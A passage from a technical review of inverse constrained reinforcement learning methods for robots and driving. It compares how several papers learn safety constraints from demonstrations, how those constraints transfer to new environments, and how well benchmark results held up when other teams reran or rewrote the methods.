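On the robots, the differences are mostly within the spread between seeds. The more accurate constraints are a clearer success, but several features of the method could explain them. It keeps the expert's cost within the budget, trains each policy from scratch, and uses a different implementation of policy training. It also runs for only five rounds on the robots, compared with 125 for the 2021 method, so the mixture never contains more than five policies. Five rounds are too few to show whether the mixture would prevent a slow oscillation.

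Kim and colleagues report results on their two Ant tasks, averaged over three seeds. The position task forbids one side of a diagonal line, and the velocity task forbids speeds above 0.75. The table compares rounds 1 and 10 with their version of a method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which estimates the constraint once. Negative numbers in the last two columns mean that the learner did better than the expert.

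| Task and method | Error of the constraint | Reward below the expert's | True cost above the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, round 1 | 0.052 | 569 | −270 |
| Position, round 10 | 0.000 | −72 | −134 |
| Position, single estimate | 0.311 | 385 | 1,958 |
| Velocity, round 1 | 0.249 | 12 | 244 |
| Velocity, round 10 | 0.006 | −47 | 22 |
| Velocity, single estimate | 0.246 | −28 | 135 |

Ten rounds clearly did better than one, and better than the single estimate, which used the same kind of constraint fitting on recordings from a different source. This supports repeated updates, but training against only the newest policy might have improved results just as much. Kim and colleagues didn't test training without the old policies. Their appendix describes the practical update as a squared-error regression with labels of 1 and −1, but doesn't state whether the learner's data include earlier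 rounds.

In another experiment, they added random noise to the expert's actions. The learned constraints no longer matched the true ones exactly, but the policies earned more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe, as the theorem would predict.

Their hardest test used a deep constraint network in a maze where an Ant robot can walk through walls but is penalized for it. With demonstrations for ten goals, the policies matched the expert's reward and violations after a single round. No past policies existed at that point, so training against them can't explain this success. The network recovered most of the walls only after further rounds. The inner problem was also unusually easy, because a planner on a 10-by-10 grid chose the route and pre-trained controllers moved the robot.

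*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, a later paper, uses a variant of Kim and colleagues' method to train a control barrier function, which corrects a given controller whenever its next action would leave the safe set. It also leaves out old policies, updating the constraint only on samples from the newest version of the corrected controller. The final controllers collided in 0% of runs with a simple moving point, 0.2% with a pendulum, 1.8% with a car and 17.1% with a quadrotor. Controllers trained on the true safety labels collided in 0%, 0.6%, 0.3% and 1.5%, respectively. Forgetting evidently didn't ruin performance on the three easier tasks. However, these systems have at most six state variables, and the method uses neither reinforcement learning to train a policy nor a multiplier, so it had fewer possible sources of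 instability.

### The costs of keeping old policies

Storing past policies takes little memory at the scale of these experiments. A policy network with two layers of 64 units has roughly 6,000 parameters on Half-Cheetah and takes about 24 kilobytes. Gaurav and colleagues warn that the set of policies can become very large before the idealized algorithm converges, but their practical version samples 50 trajectories however many policies there are. Training took 6 hours 25 minutes on Ant and 9 hours 32 minutes on Half-Cheetah, compared with 6 hours 48 minutes and 7 hours 28 minutes for the 2021 method.

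Stale data are a more serious problem. The first constraint is uninformative, so early policies may visit harmless states that the expert had no reason to visit. The squared-error formula gives these states an output of 1 for as long as they remain in the data. Keeping old data therefore preserves early mistakes as well as the ban on real shortcuts, and the constraint can end up forbidding too much. Weighting policies by their difference from the expert may make this worse, because early policies often differ most. More varied demonstrations can help. In the maze, a network trained on one goal learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while training on data from all ten goals removed most of the false walls.

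The control barrier paper tests pooled data on a small scale, but for the barrier function, not the constraint network. On the moving-point task, training the barrier function on samples from all rounds gave a collision rate of 2.2% and a success rate of 78.6%. Training it on fresh samples from the uncorrected controller gave 0% and 80.6%. The paper suggests that the pooled samples came from rounds when the constraint was still inaccurate, and so differed from the states the final controller encounters. The difference in success rate is well within the reported spread.

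The guarantees don't carry over to deep networks, which generally don't meet the convexity assumption. FTRL also requires finding the best constraint in the set, whereas Kim and colleagues take a fixed number of gradient steps per round. Their linear constraints on position and velocity come closer to the theory. The inner solver is also inexact, and its errors add directly to the bound. If the policies exceed their budgets by 5 units of cost on average, the safety bound rises from ε̄T to ε̄T + 5, and the guarantee on reward no longer holds if the solver stops short of the best policy. The extra allowance that Kim and colleagues add to early budgets raises the safety bound in the same way. In their idealized version, the solver returns a random mixture of the policies from its own training, which, unlike a single policy taken from the end of PPO training, can meet a budget on average even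 while the multiplier oscillates.

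## The view that one optimization loop should be removed

An imperfect inner solver does less harm when its problem is easier. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the constrained problem inside each round is unnecessary. Its constraint network learns the full size of the penalty, so the policy can train on reward minus cost with ordinary reinforcement learning and no multiplier. This reduces the method to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older technique of inferring a reward from demonstrations, with part of the reward already known.

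### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

Hugessen and colleagues start from the three-level game of Kim and colleagues, in which the multiplier λ and the cost c appear only as the product λc. A cost of 2 with a multiplier of 3 gives the policy the same problem as a cost of 6 with a multiplier of 1, so the multiplier is redundant if both costs are among the candidates.

Their Theorem 4.1 makes this precise. It requires the candidate costs to form a convex cone, so that whenever c is a candidate, λc is one too for every λ ≥ 0. Then

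$$\max_{c} \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \min_{\pi} \big[ J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c) \big] = \max_{c} \min_{\pi} \big[ J(\pi_E, r - c) - J(\pi, r - c) \big].$$

To prove it, write G(c) for the minimum over policies on the right-hand side.

1. The left-hand side is the largest value of G(λc) over all costs and multipliers. Setting λ = 1 gives G(c), so the left-hand side is at least as large as the right.
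2. For any c and λ, the product λc is itself a candidate cost. The maximum on the right already covers it, so the left-hand side can't be larger.

The two sides are therefore equal. G is never above zero, because the policy could always copy the expert. G reaches zero when no policy scores higher than the expert on r − c, so the goal is to find a cost that makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

The proof relies on Kim and colleagues setting the budget to the expert's own cost, which is proportional to c. With a fixed budget α, a term λα would remain unless α were zero.

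The theorem's second part assumes that rewards and costs are weighted sums of fixed features, with weights of any size and sign. ICRL is then an instance of IRL. But a cost with negative weights can be a bonus, and any difference between the policy's and the expert's average features can be penalized without limit. The policy then has to match the expert's average features exactly, and the known reward no longer affects the answer. The practical method keeps costs almost entirely positive, so only the first part of the theorem is relevant to it.

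Equal optimal values don't imply equally stable training, and Hugessen and colleagues treat the choice between the two forms as a practical question. Removing one loop may improve stability, and one reason is that the multiplier and the network can both respond to the same violation. If each rises by 10%, the penalty, which is their product, rises by 21%.

However, the shortcut example still cycles even though it has the two-level form, with a single number w as the whole penalty and no separate multiplier. GACL also has this form, with a cost that can take any positive value, yet it failed on Biased Pendulum. Removing the multiplier eliminates one source of overshoot, but the policy and the constraint network can still keep changing in response to each other.

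### Why the output layer has to change

The 2021 constraint network ends in a sigmoid, which keeps its outputs between 0 and 1. This breaks the theorem's condition, because doubling a cost of 0.6 gives 1.2, which the network can't output. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 more reward than the permitted route but crosses one forbidden state. The network can assign that state a cost of at most 1, so without a multiplier the policy keeps taking the shortcut.

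Hugessen and colleagues' basic version uses an unrestricted output and clips it to the range from 0 to 20. Clipping also breaks the condition, since doubling a cost of 15 gives 30, which is outside the range. They acknowledge this, but they rescale the rewards using a running mean and variance, so the penalties needed for training should normally fit within the range.

Clipping can also prevent the network from learning from some states. If the raw output for a state is −0.5, the clipped cost is 0 and stays there under small changes to the network's weights. The gradient is then zero, so that state's data can't raise its cost even if the policy keeps violating the constraint there.

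Their preferred version replaces clipping with a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor. The gradient through this function is never zero. Multiplying the last layer's weights and offset by any positive number also multiplies the cost by that number, as the theorem requires. Costs can still be slightly negative, in which case they act as small bonuses.

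If costs have no upper limit, the set of costs is not compact, so the regret bound of Kim and colleagues no longer applies. That bound generally doesn't cover deep networks anyway.

### One round without a multiplier

The policy trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for randomness. It also trains critics, networks that predict the total future reward or cost after an action. In the version with separate critics, each policy update has four steps:

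1. The policy acts in the simulator without the constraint, and the algorithm stores the result.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and computes their costs with the current constraint network.
3. It updates one critic, Q<sub>r</sub>, on the rewards and another, Q<sub>c</sub>, on the costs.
4. It shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of Q<sub>r</sub> − Q<sub>c</sub>.

After 5,000 such updates, the constraint network takes one gradient step, which lowers the cost of the expert's steps and raises the cost of the policy's. A full run of 5 million environment steps therefore contains at most 1,000 constraint updates. The constraint network's learning rate is 0.0001 on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker and 0.001 on the other two tasks, while the policy's is always 0.001.

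With these settings, the constraint network changes much more slowly than the policy. SAC's automatically adjusted bonus also keeps the policy's choices somewhat random. Either effect can prevent oscillation in the shortcut example, so stable training with this method wouldn't by itself show that removing the multiplier was responsible. The cleanest test would add a multiplier and keep everything else the same. Hugessen and colleagues tried to build such a version with SAC, but it performed poorly.

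### The L2 penalty, separate critics and resets

The L2 penalty adds the squared cost of the expert's steps to the loss that the constraint network minimizes:

$$L(c) = \langle c \rangle_{\text{expert}} - \langle c \rangle_{\pi} + 0.1\,\langle c^2 \rangle_{\text{expert}} .$$

The formula in the paper subtracts the first two terms in the wrong order, which would raise the expert's costs. The paper's algorithm listing has the correct order.

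If a step makes up a share a of the policy's data and a share b of the expert's, the best cost for it is

$$c = 5\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right).$$

A step that the policy takes twice as often as the expert gets a cost of 5. The cost of a step that the expert never takes has no best value and keeps rising for as long as the policy takes that step.

The sparsity penalty of Anwar and colleagues also covers the policy's steps, which matters in the shortcut example. The cycle there depends on that penalty lowering w after the policy has abandoned the shortcut. The L2 penalty doesn't affect w, because the expert never takes the shortcut. With the L2 penalty and a step size of 0.1, w rises to 1 in ten rounds and stays there, and the policy switches to the permitted route and doesn't switch back.

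However, the L2 penalty can't correct a false prohibition on a harmless state that the expert never visited. If an early policy visited that state, the prohibition may remain after later policies stop going there. Updates for other states may weaken it, as may weight decay, which pulls all the network's weights slightly towards zero, but neither targets the error.

The penalty also assumes that every expert step is safe. Hugessen and colleagues tested the full method on Half-Cheetah with expert data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The final violation rate was still close to zero in all three cases, although the reward varied a lot between seeds.

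Separate critics address a different problem. A single critic for r − c must be updated whenever the constraint network changes, even though the reward function stays the same. With two critics, changes to the constraint directly affect only the cost critic. Lagrangian methods typically use separate critics, so some of their apparent advantage over simpler methods could come from the critics and not the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues also found that training without the cost critic for the first 500,000 steps helped.

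The resets are meant to counter a loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time adapts poorly to new targets. This is a particular risk in ICRL because the true reward is available from the start while the learned cost keeps changing, so early training can bias the policy towards unconstrained behaviour. Periodically resetting the last layer removes some of what the network has learned but keeps the earlier layers. When Hugessen and colleagues combine resets with separate critics, they reset only the cost critic.

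They tested these changes on the benchmark's five robot tasks, with five seeds and 5 million steps per run, and averaged performance over the last 50 test episodes. Across tasks, they compared the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half of the results, and the average shortfall from a target score.

| Change | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty instead of clipping | clear gain, statistically significant on all statistics but the median | small rise, not significant |
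| Separate critics added to L2 | slight fall | similar |
| Resets added to L2 | little change | slight rise |
| Both added to L2 | slight gain, significant on some statistics | slight fall on most statistics |

The L2 penalty had the largest effect, especially on Walker. Separate critics and resets helped only when used together. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that this combination lets the reward critic keep learning undisturbed while the cost critic adapts faster. It made a larger difference on Biased Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, but results there varied widely between seeds.

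The L2 and clipping versions also differ in their output functions, so the gain from L2 could come from restoring the gradient, removing the upper limit of 20, or the penalty itself. No version in this ablation has a multiplier, so the ablation can't show what removing the multiplier contributes. The evidence for that comes from the comparison with MECL and GACL, and MECL also differs in using PPO.

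Hugessen and colleagues report substantial variance on individual tasks, call reducing it a priority, and say they can't conclude that IRL is better in all cases. Their method needed little tuning, though. Apart from choosing between two learning rates for the constraint network, they used the same settings on all five tasks.

### A test on a robot car

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the method to Duckietown, a platform for experiments with small self-driving robots. The known reward is for speed, and the constraint to learn is to stay in the right-hand lane. The expert is a program that steers towards a point further along the lane's centre, using exact positions that only the simulator provides. The learner uses the leaky ReLU and the L2 penalty, but not separate critics or resets.

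The experiment compares it with three other policies trained on the speed reward alone, a hand-designed reward, and a reward that IRL learns from scratch. Each policy trained for 4 million steps with three seeds and was then evaluated for 50 episodes on a track used in training.

The policies trained with the hand-designed reward and the fully learned reward were relatively good at staying in the lane but hardly moved forward. The constraint learner drove well but spent more time outside the lane than those two policies. It spent more time in the lane than the policy trained on speed alone, nearly twice as much on the larger track. The learned penalty therefore clearly improved lane-keeping but didn't enforce the constraint.

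The experimenters deployed the policy from the best of the three seeds on the real robot. It completed a few laps of a real track built to resemble the simulated one, without any special preparation for the move from simulation. The result is encouraging, but choosing the best seed hides the variation between seeds, which matters for judging stability. Also, none of the three comparison policies learned a constraint with a multiplier.

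### What an explicit constraint costs and protects

Yue and colleagues ask what might be lost when a penalty added to the reward replaces an explicit constraint. The simplified approach, which they call inverse reward correction, looks for any correction Δr that makes the expert's policy optimal for the reward r + Δr. An explicit constraint instead has to make the expert's policy optimal among the policies that stay within a budget.

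They first compare how many samples each approach needs in an environment with finitely many states S and actions A. Their algorithm can query any state and action, and in return it receives a random next state and an expert action. It stops when it has estimated the whole set of valid corrections, or of valid costs, to an accuracy ε. The number of samples is at most

$$n_{\text{correction}} \le \tilde{O}\!\left( \frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2} \right), \qquad n_{\text{constraint}} \le \tilde{O}\!\left( \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2} \right).$$

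Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of rewards with each step into the future, and R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward. The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors. The bound for constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7, the value used in the grid experiments, and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

The extra work comes from estimating how much more reward each action would earn than the expert's choice, because an action the expert avoids is evidence of a constraint only if it would have earned more. The quantity σ grows when the smallest of these differences is close to zero, because the constraint is then hard to detect.

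Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning a constraint always takes more samples. They also concern the data needed to estimate the environment and the expert, not oscillation. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, though, the correction converged faster on all four 7-by-7 grids.

Like the learned penalties described earlier, corrections can be too small for a new reward. Yue and colleagues give an example in a small grid where the goal is worth 10 and the direct path crosses a forbidden cell. With a correction of −3 on that cell, the direct path is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the policy takes the detour. They then raise the goal's reward to 20 and make movement in some cells less predictable. The direct path is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the policy enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have had the same effect, because the detour would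 then be worth only 4.8.

An explicit hard constraint doesn't have this problem, because it rules out every state-action pair with a learned cost above zero, however high the reward. Yue and colleagues prove this for pairs that would earn more than the expert's choice in both environments. The proof doesn't cover dangers that exist only in the new environment.

An explicit constraint can also fail when the budget is above zero. In one example from Yue and colleagues, the true cost of a cell is 1, the learned cost is 0.85 and the budget, ignoring discounting, is 0.8. Both costs exceed the budget, so both rule out the direct path through the cell. In the new environment, the robot slips off that path 10% of the time, which lowers the expected costs to 0.9 and 0.765. The learned constraint now permits a path that the true one forbids. Changing only the reward doesn't cause this failure. On one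 grid with a positive budget, they raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction became unsafe at 1.6, while the explicit cost remained safe throughout.

Their main grid experiments increased the randomness of movement from 5% to 10% and the goal's reward from 1 to values between 2 and 15. With three seeds, the explicit costs led to safe policies with rewards close to the expert's, whereas the corrections led to violations.

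They also tested transfer on Half-Cheetah, again with three seeds. The new environment multiplied rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction reached a violation rate of zero faster in the original environment but didn't prevent violations in the new one, where the explicit cost did better. They used Hugessen and colleagues' basic version of the correction with clipping, not the version with the L2 penalty. The basic version normally rescales rewards. If it also did so in the new environment, the factor of 1.1 would largely cancel out, and the noise would be the more likely cause of the violations.

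### Two ways to reuse a learned cost

Hugessen and colleagues claim that their method loses no transferability, because the learned cost equals an ICRL constraint up to a scale factor. The apparent conflict with Yue and colleagues arises because the two papers assume different procedures in the new environment. Yue and colleagues add the old correction to the new reward without rescaling it. Hugessen and colleagues would treat the learned cost as a constraint and train a new multiplier for it.

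A new multiplier would solve the grid example. In the new environment, the direct path is worth 9.8 before any penalty. The old penalty of 3 reduces this to 6.8, still above the detour's 4.0, but a multiplier of 2 doubles the penalty and reduces it to 3.8. The multiplier would keep rising until the policy stopped entering the cell. It therefore returns during transfer, but adjusting it is easier than in the original training because the cost is now fixed.

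With a budget of zero, this procedure requires the learned cost to be exactly zero on everything that is allowed. Otherwise the budget is impossible to meet, as with the sigmoid scores of the 2021 method. The L2 penalty pushes costs towards zero only on the expert's steps, and a leaky ReLU rarely outputs exactly zero. A positive budget has to match the scale of the learned cost. If the learned cost is three times the true one, the budget must also be three times as large, but the true scale is unknown. The expert's average learned cost could serve as a budget, although the right amount may differ in the new environment.

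A correction, as Yue and colleagues define it, may not be usable as a constraint, because it can include bonuses for the expert's actions or small penalties on harmless alternatives as long as the expert's policy is optimal. Hugessen and colleagues allow only positive costs, which rules out most bonuses but not needless penalties. Learning a cost without a multiplier and then enforcing it with a new one in a changed environment would settle the disagreement, but neither paper tests this.

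Explicit constraints can also transfer poorly when the dynamics change, because their stopping margin depends on how the robot moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only what all of them forbid. Research on reward learning has similarly found that rewards can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choosing the dynamics to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. A cost learned in a single environment may therefore transfer poorly whether or not it was trained with a multiplier.

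### Limiting value estimates without an explicit constraint

A more radical option is to avoid learning a constraint at all. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, propose SafeQIL, which changes the policy's Q-values instead of using a cost budget or multiplier. Q-values estimate the total reward that will follow an action in a given state.

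A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs to the demonstrations. The critic then learns from a mixture of the task reward and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

$$R = \varphi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-\varphi(s)\big) \log \varphi(s) .$$

With a task reward of 1, R is about 0.89 when φ is 0.9 and about −1.97 when φ is 0.1. An action that leads back to familiar states can still have a high Q-value, so the policy can learn to return to them after leaving. Papadopoulos and Vouros contrast this with the trajectory scores of the 2021 method, where one step outside the demonstrations can make the whole trajectory look infeasible.

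SafeQIL also limits how attractive an unfamiliar state can appear. For each state the policy visits, it finds the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the value of the expert's action there, written B. It then adds this penalty to the critic's loss, with a weight of 1 − φ(s):

$$\big( \max(Q(s,a),\, B) - B \big)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero when Q is below B and grows when Q exceeds it. The paper describes the search as minimizing cosine similarity, but that would find the least similar state, so the search presumably maximizes it.

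This replaces the explicit constraint and the constrained policy problem but doesn't end the alternation. SafeQIL updates the discriminator on new policy data at every training step, along with the critics and the policy, so the rewards and the weights on the value limits keep changing, as they do with a constraint network. It restrains the discriminator with a gradient penalty of the kind used in GANs.

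Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the components on a task in which a simulated point robot moves to a goal past hazards, using 40 human demonstrations and three seeds. The complete method had a safety cost of 34.2 ± 2.7 per episode, compared with 29.0 ± 14.0 without the limit on Q-values and 30.3 ± 19.1 when the limit was chosen without regard to similarity. On this task, the limit seems to have made results more consistent between seeds but not safer on average, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The human demonstrator had a cost of zero, so the complete method was still much less safe than the demonstrator.

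Larger datasets generally made performance worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute this to changes in the demonstrator's strategy between sessions, which paired similar states with conflicting actions and so put conflicting limits on the values of those states.

SafeQIL is also harder to reuse than the other methods. Its Q-values combine safety with the reward of one particular task, so a new reward requires new training. The discriminator could be reused, but it only identifies states the demonstrator visited, and a new task may require going to safe states the demonstrator had no reason to visit.

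## How published results fared when others reran or rewrote the methods

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from the researchers who proposed them. Outside researchers have tested the 2021 maximum-entropy method more than the others, because several later teams used it as a baseline. Liu and colleagues built a version for their benchmark. Hugessen and colleagues reran that version and then tried to reimplement the method from scratch, and Papadopoulos and Vouros adapted the original code to new tasks. Each team was also presenting its own method, so none set out purely to replicate the earlier work.

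### The claims from 2021

Anwar and colleagues reported expert-level results on Half-Cheetah and Ant for their own method and for GACL (which they call GC), and much worse results for BC2L (which they call BC). They also tested a small grid called LapGridWorld, where an agent earns 3 points each time it moves onto a marked tile of a rectangular track. An agent without constraints steps back and forth over one tile instead of going around the track, and the learned constraint stopped this.

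The maximum-entropy method did better than GC only in the transfer experiment, so the case for the more complicated method rests mainly on that result. Anwar and colleagues described their method as able to learn arbitrary constraints in high-dimensional problems, as long as whether a step is allowed doesn't depend on earlier steps. Their evidence was one grid and one straight boundary. They published curves but no table of final scores, so later teams could check the ranking of the methods but had no exact scores to compare with their own.

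### The benchmark's scores

Liu and colleagues ran four methods under common settings, with the same network sizes and five seeds on the robot tasks. They also built a driving task from recordings of German highway traffic, cut into 3,041 scenarios, and ran it with three seeds. The agent controls one car among the recorded ones and has to infer either a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum gap of 20 metres.

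The fourth method, VICRL (variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning), was their own. Its network gives each step a probability distribution over scores, rather than the single score that MECL's network gives. It outputs two positive numbers, u and v, which define a Beta distribution between 0 and 1 with mean u/(u + v). With u = v = 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the network is very uncertain whether the step is allowed. With u = v = 50, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.05.

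Training maximizes

$$\big\langle \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \zeta) \big\rangle_{\zeta \sim q} \; - \sum_{(s,a)} D\big(\mathrm{Beta}(u,v) \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(u_0,v_0)\big),$$

where q stands for the network's current distributions and 𝒟 for the demonstrations. The first term is the likelihood that MECL maximizes, averaged over sampled scores. The second keeps each distribution close to a fixed starting guess, Beta(u₀, v₀). It replaces the sparsity penalty of the 2021 method and also regulates how wide the distributions are.

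The policy trains on costs drawn from these distributions. Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's lower violation rates to the policy having to satisfy all the sampled constraints, which makes it cautious. That explanation is incomplete if the budget applies to the average cost, because the average depends only on the mean of each distribution, not its width. An appendix caption mentions a variant called VICRL-VaR. If VaR stands for value at risk, a measure of bad outcomes, that variant would also respond to the width.

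Each cell below gives the feasible reward and then the violation rate.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 3,478 / 0% | 870 / 47% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Blocked Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 11,956 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 / 100% | 5.73 / 58% | 1.02 / 73% | 6.64 / 39% |
| Blocked Walker | 28 / 0% | 49 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
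| Blocked Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 142 / 84% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | −19.3 / 14% | −0.3 / 33% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% |
| Highway, minimum gap | −17.0 / 19% | 3.8 / 33% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% |

The claim that GC matches the maximum-entropy method roughly held on the two original robots but not on the new tasks. On Half-Cheetah, GACL had no violations and earned slightly more reward than MECL, but it did somewhat worse on Ant. In the new tasks, GACL earned about nine times as much reward as MECL on Swimmer but less than a quarter as much on Walker. On the highway, it had the lowest violation rates but drove off the road much more often than the other methods.

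The claim that a plain classifier is far worse held on Half-Cheetah but not in general. On Ant, BC2L's reward was 40% higher than MECL's, and neither violated the constraint. BC2L's reward was also higher on Biased Pendulum and Swimmer, with somewhat fewer violations.

The two methods are close relatives, which may be why their order changes so easily. Both use the same policy solver, and their constraint networks differ only in the training loss. Suppose a step makes up a share a of the policy's data and a share b of the expert's. Leaving out importance weights and the sparsity penalty, each update moves the network's raw output for that step, before the final squashing function, in proportion to

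$$\text{MECL: } (b-a)(1-\zeta), \qquad \text{BC2L: } b\,(1-\zeta) - a\,\zeta .$$

For a shortcut the expert never takes, b is zero. If its score is currently 0.99, BC2L lowers it with a strength of 0.99a and MECL with only 0.01a. Once the score has fallen to 0.01, the strengths are reversed. BC2L therefore forbids new behaviour quickly and then weakens, while MECL starts slowly and keeps lowering the score. They also differ on steps that both the policy and the expert take. BC2L settles at a score of b/(a + b), which is close to 0.5 when the shares are similar, whereas MECL pushes the score towards 0 as long as the policy takes the step even slightly more often than the expert does. Neither rule is obviously better for every task.

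VICRL earned the highest reward on three of the five robot tasks, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no method was consistently best. On Biased Pendulum, all four methods did badly, even the highest-ranked. A cart that balances the pole at x ≥ 0 for all 100 steps, ignoring the higher reward on the left, earns 10 without any violation, but no method averaged more than 6.64.

### Changes in measures and settings

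A violation rate of 40% on Half-Cheetah doesn't necessarily contradict the near-zero curve reported in 2021. Anwar and colleagues plotted breaches per time step, so a single breach in each of 40% of the episodes would appear as only 0.04%. The real gap between the results is probably larger than this calculation suggests, because a robot that runs backwards past −3 tends to stay there.

The reward measures are easier to compare. Anwar and colleagues evaluated rewards in an environment that ends the episode at the first constraint violation, so their "true reward" is nearly the same as the benchmark's feasible reward.

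The tasks that produce the rewards are less alike. The standard Half-Cheetah and Ant tasks reward only forward movement. Anwar and colleagues changed them to reward distance in any direction. Liu and colleagues describe similar rewards but list a penalty for large actions on Half-Cheetah and a bonus for staying balanced on Ant. A robot gets that bonus for standing upright well away from the boundary, so a high score on Ant doesn't necessarily reflect a better constraint.

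The benchmark also used a larger constraint network for Half-Cheetah, with three hidden layers of 64 units, while Anwar and colleagues used one hidden layer of 20. If the input consists of 18 state values and 6 action values, this raises the number of parameters from 521 to 9,985. A larger network can use many more incidental differences in gait to separate the two sets of recordings, and 10 expert trajectories may not be enough to rule those differences out. This could explain part of MECL's result on Half-Cheetah, but nobody in these papers varied the network size to test it.

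Tuning is another possible cause. Anwar and colleagues searched for settings and chose different ones for each robot. The multiplier starts at 1.0 with a step size of 0.1 on Half-Cheetah, but at 0.1 with a step size of 1.0 on Ant. Liu and colleagues took most of the remaining settings, including the learning rates, from earlier work. However, the 2021 paper has no settings for Biased Pendulum, Walker or Swimmer, and MECL's two highest violation rates were on Biased Pendulum and Swimmer.

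The main conditions changed from paper to paper as follows:

| | 2021 paper | Benchmark | 2024 rerun | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation measure | breaches per step | share of episodes with a breach | share of episodes with a breach | total cost per episode |
| Policy learner for the 2021 method | PPO | PPO | PPO; SAC in the rewrite | PPO |
| Demonstrations | simulated expert | simulated expert | the benchmark's | human, by keyboard |
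| Settings for the 2021 method | chosen for each task | common to all methods, mostly from earlier work | the benchmark's | best of three, chosen on one task, plus VICRL's best |
| Seeds on robot tasks | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The 2022 test by Gaurav and colleagues, described earlier, is also hard to reconcile with these results. In that test, the 2021 method's policy came fairly close to the expert's on Half-Cheetah, but the method failed completely on Ant. In the benchmark, MECL had many violations on Half-Cheetah and none on Ant. Gaurav and colleagues had moved the boundary to −1 and judged the constraint itself as well as the policy. All four of them also worked on the benchmark, so the two tests are independent of the 2021 team but not of each other.

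### A rerun and a rewrite

Hugessen and colleagues reran MECL and GACL with the benchmark team's own code and settings, which avoids the suspicion that they had built weak copies of rival methods.

Their basic method, with clipped costs and no multiplier, had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of four summary statistics. It also generally earned more reward, though the difference was not always significant. The full version, with the L2 penalty, separate critics and resets, beat MECL on all four statistics for reward and on three for violations. Results on individual tasks were less clear. On three of the five tasks, at least one of their versions earned clearly more reward than MECL at a similar violation rate, while on the other two the ranges overlapped.

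The rerun supports one of the benchmark's findings, that MECL leaves a lot of room for improvement on these tasks. It can't confirm the benchmark's individual scores, because Hugessen and colleagues present their results as plots. They also left out two of the four methods, VICRL because they weren't studying Bayesian inference and BC2L apparently because earlier work had found it to underperform. The benchmark's table doesn't support that reason for leaving out BC2L, which earned more than MECL on three of the five tasks. Because of these omissions, the rerun didn't check the surprising reversal on Ant.

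The comparison also mixes two changes, because MECL trains its policy with PPO and Hugessen and colleagues use SAC. The learner alone can affect results a good deal. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's tests, unconstrained SAC got higher reward than unconstrained PPO on all four tasks, under both PPO settings.

To remove this difference, Hugessen and colleagues rewrote the 2021 method with SAC and had considerable difficulty reproducing the benchmark's results. They tried learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001 for the constraint network and 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier. They trained all six combinations for 3 million steps on each task, versus 5 million for their own method. No combination worked well on every task, and they describe the performance as low compared with the benchmark's. Their appendix shows training curves but gives no final scores.

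However, performance may not have been low on every task. On Walker, the reward axis of their plot runs to 1,200, while MECL scored 127 in the benchmark. Some setting probably earned far more than 127 at some point in training, unless the axis extends that far only to fit an error band. The problem may have been inconsistency across tasks as much as low rewards.

This is the most direct failure to reproduce the method, but it has several possible explanations besides a weakness in the method. The search didn't include the original settings. Anwar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for the constraint network, ten times the highest value in the search, and multiplier step sizes of 0.1 and 1.0, 10 and 100 times the highest value. The original values might not have worked either, though, because the right step size depends on how often the code updates the multiplier, and SAC code usually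 makes many more updates than PPO code.

Hugessen and colleagues also note that Kim and colleagues had built a similar method on SAC, with extra components to help it converge, including regular training of the policy to copy the expert. Hugessen and colleagues left those components out. The two results are compatible if multiplier-based training with SAC needs components like these to converge.

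SAC may also be less suited to a changing constraint. Its stored experience comes from many older policies, and it must relearn its estimate of future cost from that experience each time the constraint network changes. Hugessen and colleagues' method has the same problem, but it changes the constraint slowly and has no multiplier that reacts to errors in the estimate. The failed rewrite therefore suggests that the 2021 method doesn't carry over easily to another learner, but it isn't evidence that the published PPO results were wrong.

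### Demonstrations that break the constraint

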